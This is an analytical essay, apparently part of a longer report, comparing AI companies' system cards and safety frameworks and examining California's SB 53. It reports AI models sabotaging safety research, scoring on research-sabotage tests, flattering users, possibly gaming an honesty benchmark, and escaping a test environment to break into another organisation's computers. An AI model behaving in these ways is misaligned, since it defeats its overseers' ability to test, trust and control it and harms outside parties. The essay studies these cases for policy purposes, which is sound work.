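The best-known cards of 2026 are very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319 pages when it came out in June, and a revised copy has 317. (The two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners.) OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has 80 pages. The main safety document for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), has 26, including the cover.

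Anthropic's card and Google's report differ in scope, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic discloses 12 times as much as Google. Google's report covers only severe risks, and the company describes other matters in a separate model card. Anthropic's card includes more than 50 pages on what the model does well and more than 30 on its possible welfare. It ends with a list of web pages that the model could not open during one test. The list is of some use to researchers checking whether the model could look up the answers, but most readers will learn nothing from it.

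Comparing sections on the same subject is fairer. Anthropic's section on chemical and biological tests is about 16 pages long, OpenAI's is about 11, and Google's, which also covers radiological and nuclear risks, is about three. The gap between Anthropic and Google is still large, but smaller, at about 5 to 1.

Even within one subject, a short passage can be more informative than a long one. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older cybersecurity test but completed none of the 13 in a newer one from start to finish. Readers can compare the next model's results with these numbers. By contrast, the blogger nostalgebraist complains in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* about a 120-page document full of statistics whose conclusions were best defended by assuming that its authors had other reasons they "didn't talk about anywhere".

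Long cards also take more time to read. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 cards totalling about 476,000 words, and the system cards among them averaged 30,700 words. Companies run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings, so reading two cards may not show which model is safer. Even Mowshowitz, who read the 319-page Fable 5 card for *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, admitted to skipping various things in it, and less patient readers have to rely on the summary.

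### Comparing the same passage in 2023 and 2026

Comparing what companies wrote about one risk at two dates is a more direct test than counting pages. OpenAI and Anthropic have always reported how their models respond to harmful requests, such as those about violence or self-harm. The table compares the passages on harmful content in the GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 cards, the passage on harmful prompts in the Claude 2 card, and the paragraph on safeguards in the summary of the Fable 5 card.

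| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Fable 5 summary (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | None | Scores for seven models in eight categories, and forecast rates per 100,000 replies | 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply that software flagged as harmful | None |
| Test conditions | Testers deliberately probed an early version | Difficult examples, without the safeguards that surround the released model | Automatic scoring, then a manual check | None |
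| Stated limits | Few | Error rates don't represent ordinary use, and automatic labels may be imprecise | Few | Fixes in training still to come |
| Admitted failures | Five kinds of harmful content, with examples | More gore, and a forecast rise in sexual content | One attempt to bypass the safeguards worked about half the time | Worse replies on suicide and self-harm, and gaps in child safety |

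OpenAI's reporting on harmful content improved. In 2023 it listed the kinds of harmful content that testers had obtained from an early version of GPT-4, and printed some of that version's answers beside the released model's refusals. Readers couldn't tell from these examples how often such answers occurred. In 2026 OpenAI reported that the main GPT-5.6 model avoided forbidden gore on 71% of difficult prompts, down from 80% for its predecessor, and that the smallest model did so on 59%. It also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

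Anthropic's passages, by contrast, became less specific. The 2023 passage gave the number of prompts and the number of failures, whereas the 2026 summary says only that some replies got worse. This comparison is partly unfair, since the 2026 results follow in a long section on safeguards. But the summary is the part most people will read, and they can't tell from it whether the decline was slight or serious. Four passages on one type of risk also can't represent whole cards.

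Google's reporting on biological risks has changed less than its length suggests. Reed and colleagues criticised the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparing the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. Google's main chart for Gemini 3 Pro again compares it with earlier Gemini models, and the accompanying text gives no scores for human experts. The newer report does describe a wider range of evidence, including interviews of the model by experts and an outside laboratory trial with novices. But Google describes most of those results in phrases that are hard to disprove, such as "generally high levels of scientific accuracy".

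Google also changed its threshold between models. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached Google's early-warning level for chemical and biological risks. Gemini 3 Pro did better on at least one biology test but did not reach the level, because Google had since redefined it to reflect expected real-world harm. The new definition may well be better, and Google disclosed the change. But the change resembles outcome switching in clinical trials, because readers can't tell from the result alone whether the model or the standard changed.

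### An outside review of the Fable 5 card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, made a broader comparison of the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its staff assessed the documents without testing the models.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's private testing software, others on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers can't use. The other companies' cards had the same problem. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data, though it had stopped disclosing some details about such leaks.

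The reviewers' most serious criticism is that the card gives too little prominence to results that show worse behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. Anthropic included this result in the card, but the summary at the front doesn't mention it and describes the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8. CAISS considers the way the card reports declines like this the clearest sign that it presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

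The criticism is weaker on other points. CAISS also names self-harm as an area where the model got worse, and Anthropic did mention that in its summary. CAISS reports a decline on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, while Anthropic reports the best result yet on one outside test. Both can be true, since Anthropic adds that the model scored between two of its predecessors on tests of coding and computer use, and so did worse than one of them. A company with many test results can choose which one to put in the summary without writing anything false.

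At least one error in the summary, however, overstated the risk. The summary first described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", and Anthropic corrected this to "very low" two weeks later to match the main text.

If the CAISS reading is right, only a patient reader would have noticed the finding in the card. A rule that only required the finding to appear somewhere would not have helped hurried readers, because the card already included it.

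### What companies learned from preparing cards

A card contains test results, but it doesn't show whether the company would have run the tests anyway, since companies also test models to improve them and to decide whether to release them. The cards do include cases where testing before release led to a fix. While evaluating Fable 5, Anthropic found that it responded worse to some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions the model receives on Anthropic's own website, claude.ai, and said it was working on a fix in training. Other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their users may not have benefited.

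A year earlier, an early version of Claude 4 had been far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. According to Anthropic's card, the company had not yet dealt with this when outsiders tested the model. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a reader's commentary, argues from conventional auditing that when auditors find many obvious problems, nobody has time to look for the hidden ones. A long list of fixes may therefore mean that less obvious problems were missed.

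While checking whether Gemini 3 Pro could detect when it was being tested, Google staff searched text the model had produced during training. They unexpectedly found that it had written things such as "My trust in reality is fading" in tasks that seemed contradictory or impossible. Google DeepMind called the search early work and said it would continue monitoring. This was private learning that happened alongside work on the report, but there is no evidence that the report prompted the search.

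OpenAI's forecasts are a more convincing example of how a company can learn from a card. Before releasing GPT-5.6, staff had the model answer a sample of past conversations with its predecessor and estimated how often it would break the rules in ordinary use. A published estimate can turn out to be wrong, which gives the company a reason to check it. OpenAI wanted to check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but couldn't because it had since changed its method too much. It admitted this gap, promised to make such checks a priority, and tested the new method on GPT-5.5, where the typical error was a factor of about 1.2. American agencies rarely do anything like this with their environmental forecasts.

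Other problems surfaced only after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The company later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not specifically measured this behavior. Its GPT-5 card, published that August, included a new section on tests for it. OpenAI added the section after the failure, the reverse of the order Mitchell and colleagues had hoped for.

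The Fable 5 card may prove to be another example. In June, Anthropic judged the risk of serious harm from misaligned behaviour to be very low. Over the summer, incidents came to light involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests, and hundreds of pages of evaluation had not prepared the company for them. In the card for the next version, which came out around the start of September, Anthropic wrote of "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

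Publication can also change a company's behaviour even when it teaches the company nothing new about the model. The first version of the Fable 5 card described a safeguard that, without telling the user, made the model less effective at helping to build advanced AI systems. A day later, Willison (2026) was among those who drew attention to it, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The day after that, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that such requests go to an older model, and recorded the change in the card. Anthropic already knew about the safeguard but apparently hadn't foreseen how people would react.

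A model card can matter a great deal to outsiders for some products. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card with test results for software that detects images of child sexual abuse. Platforms had depended on a few such tools, whose makers disclosed almost nothing about how well they worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that child-safety teams now had the information they needed to use such a system as effectively as possible. Margaret Mitchell, who had presented the model card format nearly eight years earlier, was a co-author.

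### Will the cards get worse?

There is a good argument that companies will write less honest system cards as AI becomes more powerful. If a company's tests show that its model is dangerous, a candid card might lead governments to delay or restrict it. The more dangerous the model, the more the company stands to lose from candour and from a rival getting ahead in the meantime. In the worked example about testing, publishing a hazard in full cost the company $50 million. The figure would be far higher if the hazard could lead the government to halt the company's main product.

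The company may also need to mislead its own staff, who could object or leave. A card can also mislead unintentionally, when employees who sincerely believe a model is safe write confidently on weak evidence. Outsiders may be the first to notice the weakness.

Companies also face time pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models within about a week around the start of September 2026, according to Campsie and colleagues. A company in a hurry can run its main tests on an earlier version or a related model and argue that the results carry over. Google did this for the biological tests of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran a smaller set of tests on the final version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for a more powerful setting of the same model, though OpenAI tested that setting separately where it expected a real difference.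 Both arguments are reasonable, but they become riskier when there is less time to check them.

Companies will probably also rely more on AI to write the cards. Anthropic already includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment in its card. Problems are most likely when AI drafts are good enough to publish but not yet reliable. People check or discard drafts that are worse than this, and there may be little to worry about once AI writes very well.

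Outsiders may also find the evidence harder to judge, because companies have more trade secrets to protect as their research speeds up, and more of the argument in a card may depend on facts that readers can't see. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Even good scores on behavioural tests may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on such tests.

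Several factors have the opposite effect. AI can repeat experiments and read far more test records than people can. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, a search human testers could not have matched. As models become more dangerous, companies also have more reason to take the cards seriously, and governments, rivals and independent evaluators such as METR have more reason to read them critically.

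So far, the record doesn't show a general decline in what companies disclose about safety. The average score on the Stanford index fell in 2025, but the questions had changed. OpenAI's passage on harmful content became much more informative between 2023 and 2026. Campsie and colleagues report that xAI published its first extensive model card with Grok 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* added the company's first separate tests of how its models treat users under 18. Anthropic volunteered that its decision to place Mythos 5 below its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

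A decline in the cards might appear first in their summaries. Removing a bad result is risky when outside testers know about it, but describing it mildly on page 3 and in full on page 130 carries almost no risk. CAISS found something like this in the Fable 5 card. Reviewers who compare each summary with the results behind it would probably notice a decline sooner than those who count tests or pages.

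Close scrutiny can discourage disclosure, because critics can only attack what a company has disclosed. Willison could object to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 because Anthropic had described it. A rival that built the same safeguard but published no card would have drawn less criticism. In the economists' theory, readers assume the worst of a seller who says nothing, so sellers don't benefit from silence. In practice, a company that admits a fault may get worse headlines than one that publishes nothing, and its lawyers will take that into account when they edit the next card.

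The Stanford index partly avoids this problem, because a company that publishes nothing gets no points. Individual critics can do something similar by asking every competitor about a fault that one company has admitted. After June 2026, for example, they could have asked OpenAI, Google and xAI whether any of their models secretly gave worse answers to certain users, and published the names of those that didn't reply.

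## California's SB 53 and the documents written to satisfy it

Since SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, AI companies that write about catastrophic risks have had to consider that California's Attorney General may read what they write. SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, which SB 53 was meant to put into practice. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers that September by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the new bill "very light-touch" and notes that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

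SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Much of a system card, such as results on self-harm or child safety, is therefore outside the law.

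### What section 22757.12 requires

The main duties are in one section of the state's business code, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces. They fall mostly on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

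- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checking whether a model has reached them
- reducing the risks it finds
- reviewing its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
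- protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure through internal governance that all this happens
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

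When the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Seven of the required items are simple facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. The other four are summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken to follow the framework. A company can meet this requirement by including these items in a system card. Under the law, companies are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

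| Duty | What breaks it | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and a report for each release | Publishing nothing | Existence |
| Cover the ten matters, the seven facts and the four summaries | Leaving one out | Content |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | A false statement, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable | Truthfulness |
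| Comply with the framework | Breaking one's own promise | Set by the company itself |

SB 53 provides almost no review of whether a safety framework is adequate. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. One ground for a penalty is failing to publish "a compliant document", so a judge might decide that an empty framework doesn't comply because it doesn't describe the company's approach. But nothing in the section lets a judge reject a clear description of a poor test. The law doesn't require external verification either. A company must describe its approach to using third parties, but that approach could be to use none.

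Two less noticed provisions could matter more for learning. The first lets a company redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but the company must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can therefore compare the two versions, which outsiders normally can't do when they suspect that lawyers have sanitized a document. The second requires a large developer to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. This channel resembles the procedure that Activision Blizzard lacked, and it is the only part of SB 53 aimed directly at what a company knows about itself.

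### What lawmakers took out

The content requirement was stricter a few months earlier. The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis describes a bill that required a company to set out its testing procedures "in specific detail". The next table compares that bill, including the committee's proposed changes, with the law.

| | Summer 2025 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Procedures in specific detail, and how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | How the company approaches thresholds and assessment |
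| Results | Results of any risk assessment under the company's protocol | Summaries |
| Outside testers | How much time and access they had, and any limits on what they could say | The extent to which they were involved |
| Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | The company's reasons, and the limits of its evidence | No equivalent |
| Risks from in-house use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
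| Audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The September analysis says that the changes, which included the good-faith exception, were meant to address opponents' concerns. Most of the deleted items would have forced a company to make claims a biologist could dispute. For example, if the invented AI company from the first section had released its model despite a catastrophic risk, it would have had to admit that its follow-up study was missing, because that was a limitation in its evidence.

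### Why a specific promise is riskier

Suppose the invented company has to write its framework before it tests the model. It could promise this:

> If a model scores 60% or more on our virology test, we will not release it until we have completed a follow-up study with human participants.

Or this:

> We consider a range of evidence about biological capabilities and carry out further assessment where appropriate.

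The model scores 71%, and the company releases it without the study. Under the first promise, the Attorney General needs only the score, the release date and the absence of a study to prove a violation. Good faith is no defence, because that exception covers statements, not broken promises, but the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. Under the second promise, the company can reply that it considered the evidence and didn't think further assessment was appropriate.

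The framework also determines how vague the system card can be. With the second promise in place, the company could publish this summary at release:

> We assessed the model for catastrophic risks under our framework. Taken together, the evidence did not indicate that the model had reached our thresholds. No outside evaluators took part.

This summary is hard to prove false when the only threshold is the company's overall judgement, but under the first promise it would be a lie. The company's lawyers can therefore reduce the legal risk of the later documents by making the first one vaguer.

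A $1 million penalty could make a company this careful, even though it is small relative to revenue. A company with revenue of about $20 billion a year, roughly what reports attributed to Anthropic early in 2026, takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. But it isn't clear what counts as one violation, and shareholders or injured people could use a finding against the company in their own lawsuits. Vague wording also has almost no downside for the company under SB 53, so even a small risk can be enough reason to choose it.

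The effect on testing is more mixed. Only assessments done under the framework have to appear in the report, so staff can run an exploratory test without creating a duty to publish the result. That removes some of the incentive for strategic ignorance in the worked example. Some of it remains, because a company that hasn't tested can perhaps write in good faith that the risk is low, which it couldn't do if it knew of a bad result. The word "reasonable" limits this, since a judge might not think it reasonable to be confident without testing.

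### Anthropic's two frameworks

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that the requirements would formalize what it and many other companies already did, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), on December 19 it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, using a new document called the Frontier Compliance Framework rather than the Responsible Scaling Policy.

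Anthropic says its new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The framework includes tiers for judging a model's capabilities, an approach to mitigation, and sections on protecting weights and responding to incidents. Anthropic says the Responsible Scaling Policy remains "our voluntary safety policy". That policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs" from the law.

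Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is the most critical comparison of the two. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The table compares the article's account with Anthropic's.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding under SB 53 | Voluntary |
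| Dangerous capabilities | Tiers for each kind of risk | Thresholds that trigger action |
| When a model reaches one | An approach to mitigation, but no binding measures, according to Gallagher | A named safeguard must be in place |
| If the safeguard isn't ready | No commitment to pause | Pause |

On this account, Anthropic put its detailed promises in a voluntary policy that nobody could enforce and kept the document the state could enforce general. Gallagher treats this as minimizing its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a more neutral source, supports the claim about the documents' content. It scored the voluntary policy instead of the enforceable document because the policy was "more comprehensive".

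The split has a reasonable defence. If Anthropic had filed its whole policy with the state, its lawyers would have had good reason to cut it back. With two documents, the company could keep publishing ambitious plans that readers could learn from. The voluntary policy also has some legal weight, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says, anywhere, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed to be following the policy while ignoring it, the Attorney General could probably act.

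But Anthropic can change or drop a voluntary promise without breaking the law, provided it doesn't lie about it. The company argued in its December post that SB 53 ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3 of its policy. It published the new version, so the change wasn't quiet, but SB 53 didn't prevent it.

The reasons for that change also make it less clear how much of the problem is legal. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The pressure came from the disadvantage of pausing while competitors carried on, and the policy had no legal force. Such pressure threatens what a lab learns privately as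 well as its candour, because the people under pressure decide what a test result means.

### OpenAI and an "ambiguous" sentence

OpenAI doesn't seem to have split its promises in this way when the law took effect. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, assesses the model under the company's existing policy, the Preparedness Framework, and mentions no separate compliance document. Within days, that policy was central to the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53.

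GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes and runs software, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might automate serious attacks. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests, including one in which it completed 80% of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definite proof of High capability, but said it "cannot rule out" that level and would take precautions.

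The argument was about which precautions the model needed. The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when a model with this rating is used inside the company, where a misaligned model could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. If the allegation is true, OpenAI violated its own framework, which SB 53 had made illegal.

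OpenAI had anticipated the objection in its system card. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a High cyber rating alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently for a long time. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests, that the company's experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

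Critics disputed that the sentence was unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release rather than in the release document. It also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

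Even on OpenAI's reading, its case has a weak point, because the exemption depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust test for that and relied on substitutes. It also applied two standards of proof, taking precautions on cyberattacks because it couldn't rule the capability out, but going without them on autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability.

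The card contains some evidence of the capability. OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do.

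This evidence is inconclusive. Apollo used short tasks, told the model to carry out the sabotage, and found that the model rarely deceived anyone unprompted. OpenAI had also been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, although it conceded that this monitoring wouldn't stop harm as it happened. If a company had to assume that every capability it couldn't measure was present, it would have to apply every safeguard to every model.

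The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026. The episode offered a fairly clear lesson for anyone drafting a framework, because an unclear sentence left OpenAI with an argument that a clear one would have ruled out. OpenAI promised to make the rule more explicit in future versions, which would tell readers more but would adopt the narrower of the two readings.

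The public knew enough to have this argument because OpenAI was fairly candid in its card about the missing test. The dispute shows how a safeguard that depends on a measured capability can reward a company for not measuring it, though OpenAI said it was speeding up work on such tests. OpenAI had started its internal monitoring well before SB 53 took effect, as an extension of earlier work on deceptive reasoning, so the monitoring can't be credited much to the law.

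### A threshold of 50%

xAI's framework contained the sort of number that OpenAI's rule lacked. In August 2025, the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in a model that carries out tasks than in one that chats.

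These events came before SB 53 took effect, so xAI broke no Californian law. They do show that outsiders can check a specific promise more easily, since anyone could compare 71.9 with 50 without having to interpret the word "appropriate". But xAI then argued about the scope of the rule, much as OpenAI did. A promise with a precise figure is still imprecise if the company can decide later which models it covers.

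A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. That might be coincidence, or xAI might have improved the model's honesty until it passed. xAI might also have trained the model to do well on this particular test, in which case the company would learn less about its own product from the score than before. One result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

xAI had been more specific still in its draft framework of February 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version in August no longer contained them.

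Google's case concerned which releases need to be evaluated again. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson, asked about new risk evaluations, told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on that model from the start.

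If that inference is right, people used a new frontier model for seven days without a report. SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, but it also requires the company to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. So the company largely decides when it must publish, and the same gap let companies skip model cards in 2025.

### Twelve frameworks scored

Despite these cases, there is reason to doubt that SB 53 made frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%, the lowest score. The median was 18%.

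The frameworks were written before the law took effect, and they were already vague. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Almost none described how they would find dangers they hadn't already listed. Some had weakened their commitments over time without explaining why. SB 53 addresses at least the last of these problems by requiring companies to justify material changes publicly.

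Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard and call their benchmark aspirational. Because few companies in a young industry could match the paperwork of a nuclear power station, a fairer comparison may be with what the companies themselves have already done. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could be much more specific by adopting each other's best answers.

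The scores also have limits. A company gets credit for committing to a process even if the process is badly designed, so a threshold set too high to be useful still earns marks. A careful company scores badly if it writes little. The paper also discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account. Companies may therefore learn more from writing the frameworks than the public does from reading them. This is plausible, but the researchers read only the documents and couldn't see what happened inside the companies.

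The study provides a baseline for testing whether companies' safety documents became vaguer once the promises in them were enforceable. Researchers could score the versions that companies now use to comply with SB 53 on the same 65 criteria. The most informative comparison would be between Anthropic's two documents, because the company, models and staff are the same and only the legal force differs.

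### Models below the line

All these duties depend on a threshold of 10^26 operations, which may no longer capture all frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that in training.

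The law counts the compute used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run. If Kaplan counted the same way, most of the year's Claude models weren't frontier models under SB 53, and California didn't require a transparency report for them. Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer and need a framework, because one model above the threshold is enough, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. A company could therefore comply with the law without saying anything about one of the world's most capable models.

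Anthropic published system cards for its main models whether or not SB 53 required them. Any card the law didn't require belongs with the voluntary cards of earlier years, and its quality can't be evidence of what the law achieved, good or bad.

Lawmakers could have avoided part of this problem by keeping a provision in the July bill that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only makes annual recommendations to the Legislature, starting January 1, 2027. Until the Legislature changes the definition, the law's computing threshold will become a less accurate way to identify frontier models as companies learn to build better models with less computing.

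### The case for a flexible law

Defenders of SB 53 see its lack of standards as a strength. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best practice, and that technologists should lead. The record partly supports him. If California had written a virology test into law in 2025, companies might still be running it after every model had reached the test's ceiling.

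*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest version of this argument. It says governments face a dilemma because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting for proof could leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own methods and publish what they find, and officials use the findings to write better rules later. The report calls the law a first step and treats how much detail frameworks should contain as an open question for the state. By the time it came out in November 2026, two of its contributors had moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, though its conclusions aren't especially favorable to either company.

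SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services better evidence than it gives the public. The public gets frameworks and summaries, and each company chooses how detailed to make them. The office also gets reports of critical safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use in-house. These risk summaries are confidential, like the report to a regulator that kept the company testing in the worked example. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly account of the incidents, but only in anonymous and aggregated form.

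Even the state may not hear of some important events, because lawmakers narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident so that most kinds count only if someone is hurt or catastrophic harm results. A model that escapes a test and breaks into another organisation's computers, as several did in 2026, might not qualify unless it also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

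The other half of the Carnegie slogan is even weaker. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) found that in mid-November 2026 no California law required AI companies to undergo an audit or set a safety standard that a model had to meet before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

Expert bodies could also write the rules, instead of legislators or the companies themselves. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't set technical standards, but points to accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the rules for American companies under SEC oversight. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which a government sets the goals and licensed private bodies compete to work out how to meet them. Such a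 body could raise a threshold or retire a test far faster than a legislature.

Hadfield was also one of four experts who advised California on its next steps. A November 18 press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarizes their recommendations. They recommend that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that independent testers check models during training, development and use. Most of these changes would need new legislation. Until it passes, an AI company in California can still choose how much to promise, and the Attorney General can hold it only to those promises.

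## California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing, mainly under laws much older than SB 53. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. OpenAI learned of the incident only when Hugging Face raised the alarm, and announced it on July 21.

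OpenAI has since published several reports about how its agents misbehave, and Bonta uses some of them against the company. The state also relies on OpenAI's promises about safety, which create different legal risks from the reports. A lawyer at another AI company might overlook this difference and conclude that candour is dangerous.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

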